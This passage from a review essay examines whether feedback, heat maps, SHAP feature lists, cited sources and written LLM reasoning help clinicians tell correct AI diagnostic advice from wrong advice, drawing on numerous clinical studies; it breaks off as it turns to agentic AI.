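Feedback clearly changed how much the students relied on the model, but it had much less effect on the clinicians. The students had something much simpler to learn, so this difference doesn't show that they learn better. Their model was either always right or always wrong, and four correct answers were enough to show which. The physicians who treated imaginary patients were never told whether a label was correct. They had to infer it by comparing recovery rates with and without the drug, in groups shaped by their own treatment decisions.

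The nurses and physicians in the vignette study got direct feedback, but the AI was right about half the time, so its overall record gave them almost no reason to accept or reject the next recommendation. They could do well only by recognising each error. Seeing an AI misdiagnose one patient's headache does not help a nurse spot its mistake about the next patient's rash, unless the two errors have something in common.

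Feedback can therefore teach people how often a system errs without teaching them in which cases. Real systems should be easier to learn about than the AI in the vignettes if their errors cluster in recognisable situations, such as nodules behind the heart. Clinicians would then need feedback on enough cases of that kind, and performance summaries could help by grouping them. None of these three studies gave clinicians the same cases with and without feedback, so they cannot show how much feedback helps clinicians.

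### What a clinician can infer from agreement

When no outcome arrives, a clinician still knows whether the system agreed with them. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018), Pescetelli and Yeung describe how much this can show. For a question with two possible answers, if the clinician is right a fraction *a* of the time, the system is right a fraction *b* of the time, and their errors are independent, then

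agreement rate = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

When a radiologist and a system each answer a yes-or-no question about an X-ray, they agree if both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, a radiologist who is right about 85% of X-rays will agree with a 90% accurate system on 78% of them and with a 70% accurate system on 64%. The radiologist can therefore learn which system is better without seeing any outcomes.

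But clinicians cannot tell from agreement alone that a system is better than they are. A radiologist who treats every disagreement as the system's mistake will think the 90% accurate system is right 78% of the time, less often than the radiologist is. Even a perfect system would agree with this radiologist on only 85% of X-rays, so it would seem no more accurate than the radiologist.

The radiologist could correct for this by solving the formula for *b*, but only if they knew their own accuracy. Physicians often misjudge it, according to research cited in *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* (2021). If the radiologist is right 85% of the time but believes it is 95%, the formula gives 81% for the system's accuracy, and they will think the system is much less accurate than they are when it is actually more accurate.

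People can judge a system's reliability better if they take account of how sure they were of their own answers. If a radiologist is certain that an X-ray shows a fracture and the system misses it, that is much stronger evidence against the system than a disagreement about a faint shadow. Pescetelli and Yeung tested whether people can learn about advisers without feedback. They asked 46 volunteers, who were not clinicians, which of two boxes contained more dots, and gave them advice from four virtual people, two of whom were right 80% of the time and two 60%. Half of the volunteers never learned whether individual answers were correct, but the more accurate advisers still influenced them more.

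The students without feedback in the experiments by Jones and colleagues could not learn in this way. The researchers had chosen the first four questions so that students were confident but wrong about half of them, and the model agreed with them half the time. The students therefore could not use agreement to judge the model's accuracy. The volunteers who judged dots also saw each adviser about 100 times, far more often than the students consulted the model. Clinicians can probably learn something from disagreements about findings they know well, but very little about the system's accuracy on the difficult cases where they most need help.

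Shared errors are a more serious problem. If a radiologist and a system are each right 85% of the time and make independent errors, they will agree on about 75% of X-rays. If they make exactly the same errors, they will agree on every X-ray, and the system will seem perfect to the radiologist. This could happen to some extent when a network learns from radiologists' readings, because it may also learn to miss what they miss. In further experiments, Pescetelli and Yeung linked the advisers' errors to the volunteers' own and found that, without feedback, trust followed agreement more than accuracy.

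A disagreement is at least a reason to look again. If the radiologist is 85% accurate, the system is 90% accurate, and their errors are independent, the system is right in about 61% of disagreements and the radiologist in 39%. A further test or a second reader could help settle these cases and provide some of the missing feedback. It would not reveal the errors that the radiologist and the system share, because nobody has a reason to check cases where they agree.

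## Do visual and feature-based explanations help clinicians tell good advice from bad?

Clinicians who rarely find out whether advice was correct could still judge it when they receive it if the system gave them good reasons for it. Developers have tried heat maps, lists of influential measurements and comparisons with earlier cases. An explanation helps clinicians tell good advice from bad only if it widens the gap between how often they follow correct advice and how often they follow wrong advice. But an explanation that makes them follow all advice more often can also raise their accuracy, as long as the system is usually right when they disagree with it. Many experiments can't separate these two effects.

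### What a heat map shows

Grad-CAM is a common method for making heat maps. A typical network reduces a chest X-ray to a coarse grid, often 7 squares by 7, and records how strongly each of many learned visual patterns is present in each square. Grad-CAM calculates how much the final score, say for pneumonia, would change if each pattern were slightly stronger. For each square, it multiplies each pattern's strength by this sensitivity, adds up the results and sets negative totals to zero. It then stretches the grid over the original image and colours the squares with the highest totals.

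Suppose a square contains one pattern with strength 3 and sensitivity 0.5, and another with strength 2 and sensitivity −0.2. Its total is (3 × 0.5) + (2 × −0.2) = 1.1. The radiologist sees the colour for 1.1 but not the two patterns that produced it.

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, call this missing information the interpretability gap. A dermatologist who sees a highlighted corner of a mole may find a real sign of cancer there and assume that the system used it. But the same corner may also contain a ruler or a surgeon's pen mark, which can raise the score if such marks were common in the training photographs of melanomas. The dermatologist has then only confirmed their own reasoning, because the highlight doesn't show which feature the system used.

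To test whether heat maps were faithful to the network, Chanda and colleagues scrambled the pixels in the highlighted areas and measured how much the network's score changed. A large change shows that the network used those areas, but not that its diagnosis is right. For example, if a network mistakes a fold of skin for the edge of a collapsed lung, a faithful heat map will highlight the fold, and scrambling those pixels will lower the score.

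### Feature lists and similar cases

For laboratory results and vital signs, researchers often use a method called SHAP, which divides a prediction among the measurements that went into it. In an invented example, an early-warning model gives the average patient a 10% risk of deteriorating. A fast heart rate on the ECG monitor or a fast pulse on the finger sensor adds 20 percentage points, but both together add no more than either alone. Low blood pressure adds 8 points, so a patient with all three has a risk of 10 + 20 + 8 = 38%.

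SHAP adds the measurements one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each contributes. Heart rate adds 20 percentage points when it comes before pulse and nothing when it comes after, so its average is 10. Pulse also gets 10, and blood pressure gets 8. The list accounts exactly for the model's move from 10% to 38%, but it would still add up if 38% were badly wrong. If the finger sensor had slipped and recorded a false pulse, the list would still include that reading as a reason.

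Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, showed 15 German cardiovascular professionals three explanations of the same heart-failure prediction. Most preferred a SHAP chart. The second explanation was a counterfactual, which shows how the patient would have to differ for the prediction to change. Participants liked that it suggested actions, though a change that lowers the predicted risk may not help the patient. They found the third, a short if-then rule, too superficial. The study collected opinions about a single case and did not test whether any of the explanations helped participants spot a wrong prediction.

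Software can also show a similar case or a typical example of the suggested diagnosis. It may choose the image by comparing the network's internal numbers for the new patient with those for earlier patients. A doctor can then judge whether the two images look alike. But different diseases can look alike, and the network may treat two images as similar for a reason unrelated to disease, such as coming from the same scanner.

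Researchers call an explanation local if it concerns one decision and global if it concerns how the system works in general. They disagree on whether examples are local or global. The chest X-ray study described next treats them as global, while *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians’ Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 2024) treats them as local.

### Boxes on chest X-rays

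The Radiological Society of North America's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) describes a randomised study led by Drew Prinster and Amama Mahmood of Johns Hopkins University. In 2022 they tested 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists and the rest in internal or emergency medicine. Each physician read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI assistant, which was right about six and wrong about two.

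One group saw local explanations, which boxed the important areas of the X-ray. The other saw global explanations, which compared the X-ray with a typical example of the suggested diagnosis. Radiologists on the research team prepared both kinds, so the boxes were probably neater than the heat maps that real software produces.

| | Local explanations | Global explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the advice was correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
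| Accuracy when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Average time spent on correct advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Average time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

The boxes clearly improved accuracy when the advice was correct, while chance could easily explain the small loss when it was wrong. Taken at face value, the gain of 7.5 points on correct advice is three times the loss on wrong advice, so boxes would raise overall accuracy for any system that is right more than 25% of the time. A hospital choosing between these two displays should therefore choose the boxes.

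But neither display protected physicians from errors. When the advice was wrong, they gave the wrong diagnosis about three times in four. The study had no group that received advice without an explanation, so it can't show whether either kind of explanation was better than none. The physicians also didn't record a diagnosis before they saw the advice, so it's unknown how many abandoned a correct one.

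The researchers also measured "simple trust", which combines how much a physician's diagnosis agreed with the advice and how quickly the physician decided. It was higher with boxes, by about the same amount for correct and wrong advice. Faster agreement isn't necessarily careless, because a box saves the physician from searching the whole image. But physicians who were checking what was in the box might be expected to hesitate when it showed nothing convincing. Physicians shown boxes spent only about half a second longer on wrong advice than on correct advice.

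The physicians did not rate advice with boxes as significantly more useful, so they may not have noticed that the boxes affected them. Radiologists rated wrong advice much less useful than correct advice, and the other physicians saw a smaller difference. Even with some doubt about wrong advice, most people did not reject it, as was also true of the nurses and physicians in the vignette study by Choudhury and colleagues.

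### Heat maps that showed the fault

Clinicians have the best chance of catching an error if the explanation shows what went wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) deliberately created this situation in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read short cases, including chest X-rays, of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

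Each clinician first judged two cases alone. They then judged six more with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model with a systematic bias. About half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations. Without AI, clinicians were 73.0% accurate. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy rose or fell with each kind of prediction.

| Source of predictions | Without explanations | With explanations |
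|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who understood this should have disregarded the prediction. But the explanations reduced the harm from the biased model by only 2.3 points, which could be due to chance, and they raised accuracy with the standard model by 1.5 points. Explanations that expose faults should help much more with a biased model than with a standard one, and there is no clear sign that these did.

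The explanations may still have helped. The 95% confidence interval for the 2.3-point difference runs from −2.7 to 7.2, and a benefit of 7 points would undo more than half of the harm. But the interval excludes anything close to full protection, which matters because regulators had proposed explanations as a way to limit the effect of model errors.

Clinicians may learn to ignore odd heat maps, because an odd heat map often comes with an acceptable diagnosis and so is weak evidence of a wrong one. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting radiographers’ interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, showed 12 British radiographers qualified to write diagnostic reports X-rays of arms, hands and shoulders, then the AI's heat maps, and finally its verdict of normal or abnormal. The radiographers disagreed with 45.8% of the heat maps for abnormal examinations but agreed with the AI's verdict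 in 26 of 30 presentations.

The radiographers trusted the AI more when they agreed with it, and trust was more strongly linked to agreement with its heat maps than with its diagnoses. A heat map that highlights the wrong area could therefore reduce trust in a system even when its diagnosis is right. Hardly any of the radiographers said they would change their decision because of the AI, so their trust could have had little effect on the result.

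### More trust in melanoma diagnoses

One response to these problems is to build a system that explains its diagnoses in doctors' own terms, as Chanda, Hauser and colleagues did for melanoma, the deadliest common skin cancer. Fourteen dermatologists marked the signs they could see, such as white lines or black dots near the edge, in 3,611 magnified photographs of moles and melanomas. The researchers trained a network to recognise these signs and to diagnose melanoma if it found at least two. The screen named and outlined each sign, so doctors had less to work out for themselves about why an outlined area mattered.

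In the study, 116 clinicians diagnosed images first alone, then with the AI's diagnosis, and then with its explanations as well. Their balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of melanomas and the share of harmless moles they identified correctly, rose from 66.2% to 72.3% with the AI's diagnosis and to 73.2% with explanations. The second increase could easily be due to chance. Explanations raised the clinicians' trust in the AI by about 18% and their confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12%.

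Clinicians also agreed with the AI slightly more often when they saw explanations (79.5% of cases versus 77.1%). When the AI was wrong, agreement rose from 63.0% to 67.9%. The second increase could be due to chance, but it provides no evidence that explanations helped clinicians spot errors. With explanations, clinicians were more trusting and confident but not detectably more accurate.

The clinicians' trust depended much more on whether they agreed with the AI's diagnosis than on whether they shared its reasons. On average, they rated their trust at 7.55 when they agreed with the diagnosis and 4.8 when they did not. When they agreed, having similar reasons to the AI's made only a slight difference to their trust (a correlation of 0.087). Trust was the same whether the AI displayed high or low confidence.

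Dermatologists often give different reasons for a diagnosis. When two clinicians examined the same image, the overlap between the signs they listed averaged 0.28, on a scale from 0 (no shared signs) to 1 (identical lists). The overlap between a clinician and the AI averaged 0.27. This makes it hard to judge whether a diagnosis is right by its reasons, because a dermatologist who rejected every diagnosis whose reasons differed from their own would also have to reject many of their colleagues' diagnoses.

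The best recent evidence in favour of explanations is a follow-up study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), which tested 76 dermatologists on 16 images each with an improved version of the system. Their balanced accuracy was 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis alone and 82.7% with explanations. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it amounts to only about half an image more diagnosed correctly out of each dermatologist's 16. Thirty-four dermatologists did better with explanations, 20 did worse and 22 did the same.

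The dermatologists always saw the explanations on images they had already diagnosed, so some of the gain may come from seeing the images again. The AI's balanced accuracy on the researchers' own test images was 86.5%, higher than the dermatologists' average, so they might have improved just by following it more often. However, eye-tracking showed that they looked more closely at difficult moles and at cases where they disagreed with the system, which suggests that disagreement prompted at least some checking.

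Other experiments found that explanations added little or no benefit. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's prediction. Adding a heat map raised it to 88.5%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The review rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias.

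Rezaeian and colleagues gave 28 clinicians an AI for breast ultrasound and added explanation in steps. The clinicians first saw only a diagnosis (healthy, benign or malignant), then also the probability of each, then the location of the tumour, and finally how certain the AI was about that location. More explanation did not always lead to more trust or better diagnoses. Everyone went through the steps in the same order, so practice or tiredness could have hidden a benefit or created a false one.

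### Why an average gain can mislead

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the November 2026 experiment on written explanations, also compared its simplest and fullest screens. The simplest gave one overall recommendation, while the fullest gave separate advice for each type of data and added explanations. Participants followed correct advice in 67.8% of cases with the simplest screen and 77.4% with the fullest. But they rejected wrong advice less often with the fullest screen, in 35.4% of cases compared with 43.8% with the simplest.

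The advice was right three-quarters of the time, so the gain on correct advice outweighed the loss on wrong advice. The share of decisions in which participants relied on the advice appropriately rose from 61.8% to 66.9%. If they had behaved the same way with a system that was right half the time, the share would have barely changed, from 55.8% to 56.4%. With a system that was right 40% of the time, it would have fallen from 53.4% to 52.2%.

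An experiment that uses only correct advice can't show whether explanations help clinicians tell good advice from bad. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports a benefit from explanations, but the experiment included only cases in which the advice was right, which the paper acknowledges as a limitation. In such a study, anything that makes participants follow the advice more often will make them more accurate, even an explanation with no useful content.

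### When explanations lower trust

Explanations can be useful without raising trust. An explanation that makes clinicians doubt a bad system would be more valuable than one that makes them like a good one. Appropriate reliance requires clinicians to question wrong advice and accept correct advice, and there is some evidence that explanations can help with each. Jackson and colleagues report two studies in which explanations of wrong advice lowered clinicians' trust or their sense of understanding the system, and two others in which explanations made clinicians more likely to accept correct advice.

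However, three studies in the same review found that explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. One of them was also one of the two that found greater acceptance of correct advice, so its explanations made clinicians follow the AI more often whether it was right or wrong. Of the review's 13 studies that measured performance, five found that explanations improved it, six found no effect (including Jabbour and colleagues' trial) and two found that they made it worse. Of the 10 that measured trust or related attitudes, four found an increase, three a decrease and three no change.

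Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) reviewed this question in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*. According to Kelly and colleagues' summary of the review, explanations can raise trust when they are clear, concise and clinically relevant, and can lower it or leave it unchanged when they are confusing or don't suit the task. If clarity raises trust, a clear explanation of wrong advice could lead clinicians to trust that advice more.

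A flaw in the explanation itself may also lower trust. Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust*, asked 20 radiologists and trainees in the Netherlands to assess lung nodules on seven CT scans. All saw the AI's predictions of whether each nodule was malignant. Half also saw a list of the nodule's features, including its diameter, edges and location. Trust fell over the session only in the group that saw the lists.

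Some radiologists noticed that the AI gave different predictions for nodules with similar features. Two expert radiologists, not the AI, had written the feature lists to simulate an explanation, and the participants didn't know this. The different predictions don't necessarily show that the AI was unreliable, since it may have distinguished the nodules by something not on the lists. An incomplete list from real software could mislead radiologists in the same way.

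Lower trust may still have been sensible, because even when the AI was most confident that a nodule was malignant, it had only a 38% chance of being right. But the fall in trust had no detectable effect on behaviour, as the two groups changed their assessments about equally often after seeing the AI's advice.

### Explanations that make checking easier

A more promising argument is that explanations help when they make advice easier to check. Finding a hairline fracture in one of 24 ribs takes time, but once a box marks it, a doctor may be able to see the break in a second. A box doesn't make it any easier to decide whether a hazy area is infection or fluid. On this view, explanations should help most with findings that are hard to locate but easy to recognise.

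The chest X-ray study by Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues partly supports this. When the advice was correct, physicians identified the rib fracture in 64% of readings with boxes and 46% with example images. For a hiatus hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest, the figures were 97% and 80%. For pneumonia in the right upper lung, they were 94% and 96%, although there was little room for improvement.

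Even if boxes made the AI's advice easier to check, they did not consistently help physicians reject wrong advice. When the AI wrongly reported a nodule on the X-ray with the rib fracture, 6 of 27 physicians who saw boxes gave the right diagnosis, compared with 2 of 31 who saw example images. When it wrongly reported pneumonia on a normal X-ray, 6 of 28 physicians with boxes were right, compared with 11 of 28 with example images. These groups are too small to support a conclusion about any single case.

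Boxes are likely to work better for correct advice because they make it easy to check the finding inside them. If the real problem is somewhere else, the doctor still has to search the rest of the image, and the box may draw attention away from it. If the system wrongly calls an X-ray normal, it has no finding to mark. When the AI missed the hernia, only about one physician in five found it, whichever explanation they saw.

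Haas and colleagues describe an earlier study with the same mixed result. Radiologists who saw heat maps were more accurate overall than those who saw only the AI's output, but they overruled its wrong answers less often. The argument could also explain the result of Jabbour and colleagues' trial, in which clinicians had to weigh symptoms, blood tests and an X-ray to find the cause of respiratory failure. A highlighted area on the X-ray could not settle that question. This explanation is still a hypothesis, because none of these experiments measured how much work it took to check each piece of advice.

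### When two explanations disagree

Two methods can give different reasons for the same prediction even if both are calculated correctly. In the early-warning example, SHAP assigns 10 points each to heart rate and pulse and 8 to blood pressure. Another method might remove one measurement at a time and record how far the risk falls. Removing either heart rate or pulse leaves the risk at 38%, because the other supplies the same information. Removing blood pressure lowers it to 30%. The second method therefore ranks blood pressure first and gives heart rate and pulse no importance.

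Both lists are correct, because the methods measure different things. SHAP divides credit among measurements that provide the same information, while the second method credits each measurement only with what the model would lose without it. A nurse might look for a cause of the fast heartbeat after seeing only the first list, but for bleeding after seeing only the second.

Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, showed conflicting explanations to 14 intensive care doctors and nurses in Australia. Each reviewed the cases of two patients whom an AI had correctly predicted would deteriorate, with three main reasons from each of two explanation methods. For one patient, the first method's main reason was the vital sign that later set off the ward's alarm, but the second method did not list that sign. For the other patient, both methods listed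 the sign that set off the alarm but ranked it differently.

The clinicians were not very concerned, as long as the prediction was accurate. They would examine the patient anyway, and some pointed out that different evidence often leads doctors to the same conclusion. This attitude is reasonable when an alert only prompts someone to go to the bedside. One senior doctor would trust such a system to decide which patients to see first, but not to choose a drug or a dose. Disagreement between the reasons matters more when they determine the treatment.

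The study shows less about how clinicians would cope with errors, because the researchers deliberately chose two correct predictions. On a ward, nobody knows in advance whether a prediction is correct. Participants also preferred explanations that fitted their own view of the patient, so if a system offered several, clinicians might choose the one that confirmed what they already believed. A system that offered only one would leave them unaware that another method could have given different reasons.

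### What people might learn from explanations over time

Rahman and colleagues conclude that clinicians need explanations most when a system is new and less as they become familiar with it. This is plausible, since clinicians can come to trust a system for its good track record instead of its explanations. But the researchers interviewed each participant only once, and none had used AI-based decision support at work. The conclusion therefore describes what clinicians expect, and no one has yet observed this change in practice.

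Very few experiments could test whether explanations help clinicians get better at telling good advice from bad as they use a system. Only one of the 45 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review tracked clinicians over time, for two weeks, and none gave them feedback on how well they or the system had performed. Ewals and colleagues measured trust three times, but around a single set of seven scans. The melanoma studies returned to the same clinicians to compare displays, not to follow them through months of use. In Holliday and colleagues' 2016 experiment, trust rose and then fell among people who saw explanations, but the experiment lasted at most 90 minutes and did not involve clinicians.

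Short experiments may underestimate how useful explanations are, because people may have to learn how to use them. A radiologist who worked with a nodule detector for a year might notice that it is usually wrong when the heat map centres on the collarbone, and could then treat such heat maps as a warning. The radiologist could not learn this pattern from eight X-rays without feedback.

Long use could also make explanations less useful. If most heat maps look reasonable and most advice is correct, radiologists may stop examining the maps, or come to treat any coloured patch as reassurance. To find out which happens, researchers would have to give two groups of clinicians the same advice for several months, one with explanations and one without, and count how often each group rejected correct advice and how often it rejected wrong advice.

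## Do cited sources and written reasoning improve reliance on language models?

A language model, which is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to generate text, can explain its advice in sentences and cite sources, whereas a heat map can only mark part of an image. A doctor can compare the explanation and sources with the patient's record, which might make wrong advice easier to reject, but a written explanation might also make wrong advice more convincing.

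### How an answer gets its citations

A language model working alone may cite documents that are out of date or don't exist. Developers therefore often connect it to a search system, an approach called retrieval-augmented generation. Chanda and colleagues built such a system, CORA, for their 2026 study of 46 physicians. Software cut 72 European dermatology guidelines and a textbook into short passages and converted each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts each question in the same way and collects the 50 passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. One language model checks whether these are enough to answer the question. If not, it rewrites the query and searches again, up to three times in all. The best ten passages go to a second model, instructed to answer only from them and to list the ones it used.

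Clinicians seem to like seeing sources. In *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2025), 30 urologists compared ChatGPT with UroBot, a chatbot that displays the source text behind each answer, on ten cancer cases. UroBot scored 84% for how easily they could verify its sources, compared with 35% for ChatGPT, and the urologists trusted UroBot more. But they also rated more of its recommendations as correct (73% versus 50%), so the sources may not explain the higher trust. The study collected ratings and preferences, which can't show whether a urologist would reject a wrong answer that came with a source.

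A search of this kind ranks passages by how closely they resemble the question, not by whether they answer it. Suppose a doctor asks which tablets to give a woman with severe rosacea who is six months pregnant. The search finds a guideline passage that recommends doxycycline for severe rosacea, and the model answers "doxycycline" and cites the passage. The passage is genuine and concerns the right disease, but it doesn't mention pregnancy, and doctors avoid doxycycline at this stage because it can harm the baby's teeth and bones. The citation also doesn't prove that the model used the passage, since the model may have produced the answer from its training and then cited a passage on the same subject.

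### 46 physicians and 736 decisions

The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study worked in dermatology in 21 countries, and each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first chose an answer alone, then saw CORA's answer with the passages it cited, marked whether each passage supported the answer, and made a final choice. They never learned whether the advice was correct. CORA's answers came from Llama 4 Scout, a 2025 model that hospitals can run on their own computers.

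Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with CORA. Of the 46 physicians, 37 did better with it and one did worse. The table covers the 219 decisions in which the physician and CORA disagreed and one of them was right. The last row is calculated from the study's counts.

| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, advice correct: switched to the advice | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
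| Physician right, advice wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |
| Advice was correct | 121 of 144 (84%) | 50 of 75 (67%) |

The physicians could judge sources to some extent. In these disagreements, they found a supportive citation for 71% of the correct answers and 48% of the wrong ones. But they gave this judgement too much weight, since it only modestly indicated whether an answer was correct. They took the advice in 75% of cases when they thought a citation supported it and in 25% when they didn't, although the advice was right two-thirds of the time even when they found no supportive citation.

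This led to errors in both directions. Physicians gave up 17 correct answers for wrong advice, 15 of them when they believed a citation supported it. They also turned down correct advice 61 times. They ended up right in 141 of the 219 disagreements, whereas taking the advice every time would have made them right in 171. (The published counts imply that they abandoned another six correct answers that CORA had confirmed.)

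The figures on wrong advice come from only 48 decisions. The 95% confidence interval is 17% to 53% for 8 out of 23, and 79% to 100% for 23 out of 25. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but the true gap could be very different from 57 points.

The study also doesn't show that the citations caused the gap. Chanda and colleagues recorded which citations physicians judged supportive, rather than assigning supportive ones at random. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so one who was unsure of her own answer, or already partly persuaded by CORA's, might have read the passages more generously and would have switched anyway. The researchers told physicians to rate the citations regardless of whether they thought the answer was correct, but people may not be able to separate the two judgments.

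The study also had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations. Some of the 11.8-point gain may come from the answers alone or from a second look at the question. To separate these effects, Chanda and colleagues propose showing both correct and incorrect answers with sources that support them, sources that only match the topic, sources that contradict them, or no sources.

The physicians were better placed to check sources than they would be at work, because they had to read and rate every passage and software had highlighted the relevant sentences. In everyday use, people may not open citations at all. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, cite a figure that fewer than 1% of people shown Google's AI summaries click through to a source. People can still be persuaded by citations they haven't read. Chanda and colleagues mention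 an experiment with non-experts in which citations raised trust in a language model's answers even when the researchers had picked the citations at random.

### Lay people and doctors reading the same kind of explanation

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared written explanations with visual ones. In 2024, the researchers asked 623 lay people to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 12 photographs each, with advice from an AI that was right about 10 and wrong about 2. Everyone saw the AI's diagnosis and its confidence. Some also saw a heat map, similar images or an explanation written by OpenAI's GPT-4V. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with each display.

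| Added to the diagnosis | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations had the largest effect in both directions. Compared with the bare diagnosis, they added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. On these figures, lay people would do better without the explanations if the AI were right less than about 58% of the time.

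An image model chose between melanoma and mole, and GPT-4V only wrote reasons for that choice. When the image model called one unusual but harmless mole a melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that the mole's two halves didn't match. Uneven halves are a real warning sign of melanoma, but harmless moles can have them too. A news article from MIT's Institute for Medical Engineering and Science, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing. Vague explanations may persuade because they fit almost any image and so give the reader nothing to dispute.

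The second experiment tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task. They named up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 skin photographs, with AI advice that was right about 79% of the time. Their first-choice accuracy was 11.5% without AI and rose by 21.5 percentage points with it. Physicians who saw written explanations gained the least (17.7 points) and those who saw the diagnosis alone gained the most (25.8), though this difference could easily be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed, whichever display they saw.

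Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians' expertise protected them, and Columbia University describes it as a firewall. The evidence for this is weaker than it seems, because physicians who are right 11.5% of the time have very few correct answers that the AI could change. The AI was wrong in roughly 380 of their cases. At that accuracy, they would have answered about 44 of those cases correctly, or 11 for each display. Accuracy would also stay the same if a physician replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis.

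The study's measure of deference has a similar problem. Xu and colleagues call participants "deferential" if they were never right when the AI was wrong, which happened in only two or three cases. But someone with 11.5% accuracy who ignored the AI completely would have about a 74% chance of getting all of those cases wrong. The measure therefore partly reflects ability. This could help explain why more of the 320 medical students who did the same task counted as deferential, and why deferential participants were less accurate before they saw any advice.

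The explanations may have helped physicians in a different way, by making their confidence a better guide to their accuracy. With written explanations, physicians who were more confident also tended to be more accurate (r = 0.49), whereas without AI the two were practically unrelated (r = 0.08). The correlation with explanations held even when the AI was wrong. If the effect is real, it would be useful on a ward, because a doctor who knows when to be unsure can order a test or ask a colleague.

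*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested a newer model, GPT-5.1, with 240 lay adults in Germany and Austria who had experience of buying or assessing used cars. They judged whether asking prices were reasonable. Written explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6% but did not make participants better at rejecting wrong advice.

Some participants also saw separate verdicts based on the car's photographs and on its specifications. When the two verdicts matched, people followed the overall advice more, even though it was no more likely to be right. Several citations that support the same conclusion might persuade a doctor in a similar way, particularly if they repeat one another.

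### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

The strongest result in favour of written reasoning comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to one of four groups, and each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The other three saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its five most likely diagnoses with a short comment on each, or its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than those who worked alone and 7.2 points higher than those who saw little or no explanation.

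Spitzer and colleagues' data on wrong advice don't support their conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning gave the same diagnosis as the model in 30.4% of cases, compared with 30.6% for those who saw the plain output. Faulty reasoning also didn't make radiologists less likely to accept a correct diagnosis. They agreed with 94.0% of correct diagnoses when the reasoning was faulty and 90.8% when it was sound. They seem to have judged the diagnosis on its own merits and paid little attention to the reasoning.

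Part of the gain arose because GPT-4 was more accurate when asked to reason step by step. The group shown this reasoning received correct advice on 16 of the 20 cases, compared with 15 for the plain-output group. The advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. They could no longer detect it when they compared only cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, but this comparison left out many of the cases where the advice could make a difference.

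The list of five diagnoses was the riskiest format. When the first diagnosis on the list and its explanation were wrong, radiologists still gave that diagnosis 80.0% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that readers stop thinking of other possibilities because a list of five looks complete. However, the formats were wrong on different cases, and some errors may have been harder to spot.

### Does agentic AI earn reliance or only trust?

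Newer, agentic AI systems decide when to use tools such as a literature search, a clinical calculator or an image analyser, and can display each step. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a woman with poorly controlled asthma and a racing heartbeat. Without tools, the model recommended adenosine, the standard first treatment. When it could use tools, it looked up whether adenosine is safe in asthma, found a guideline against it and correctly switched to verapamil.

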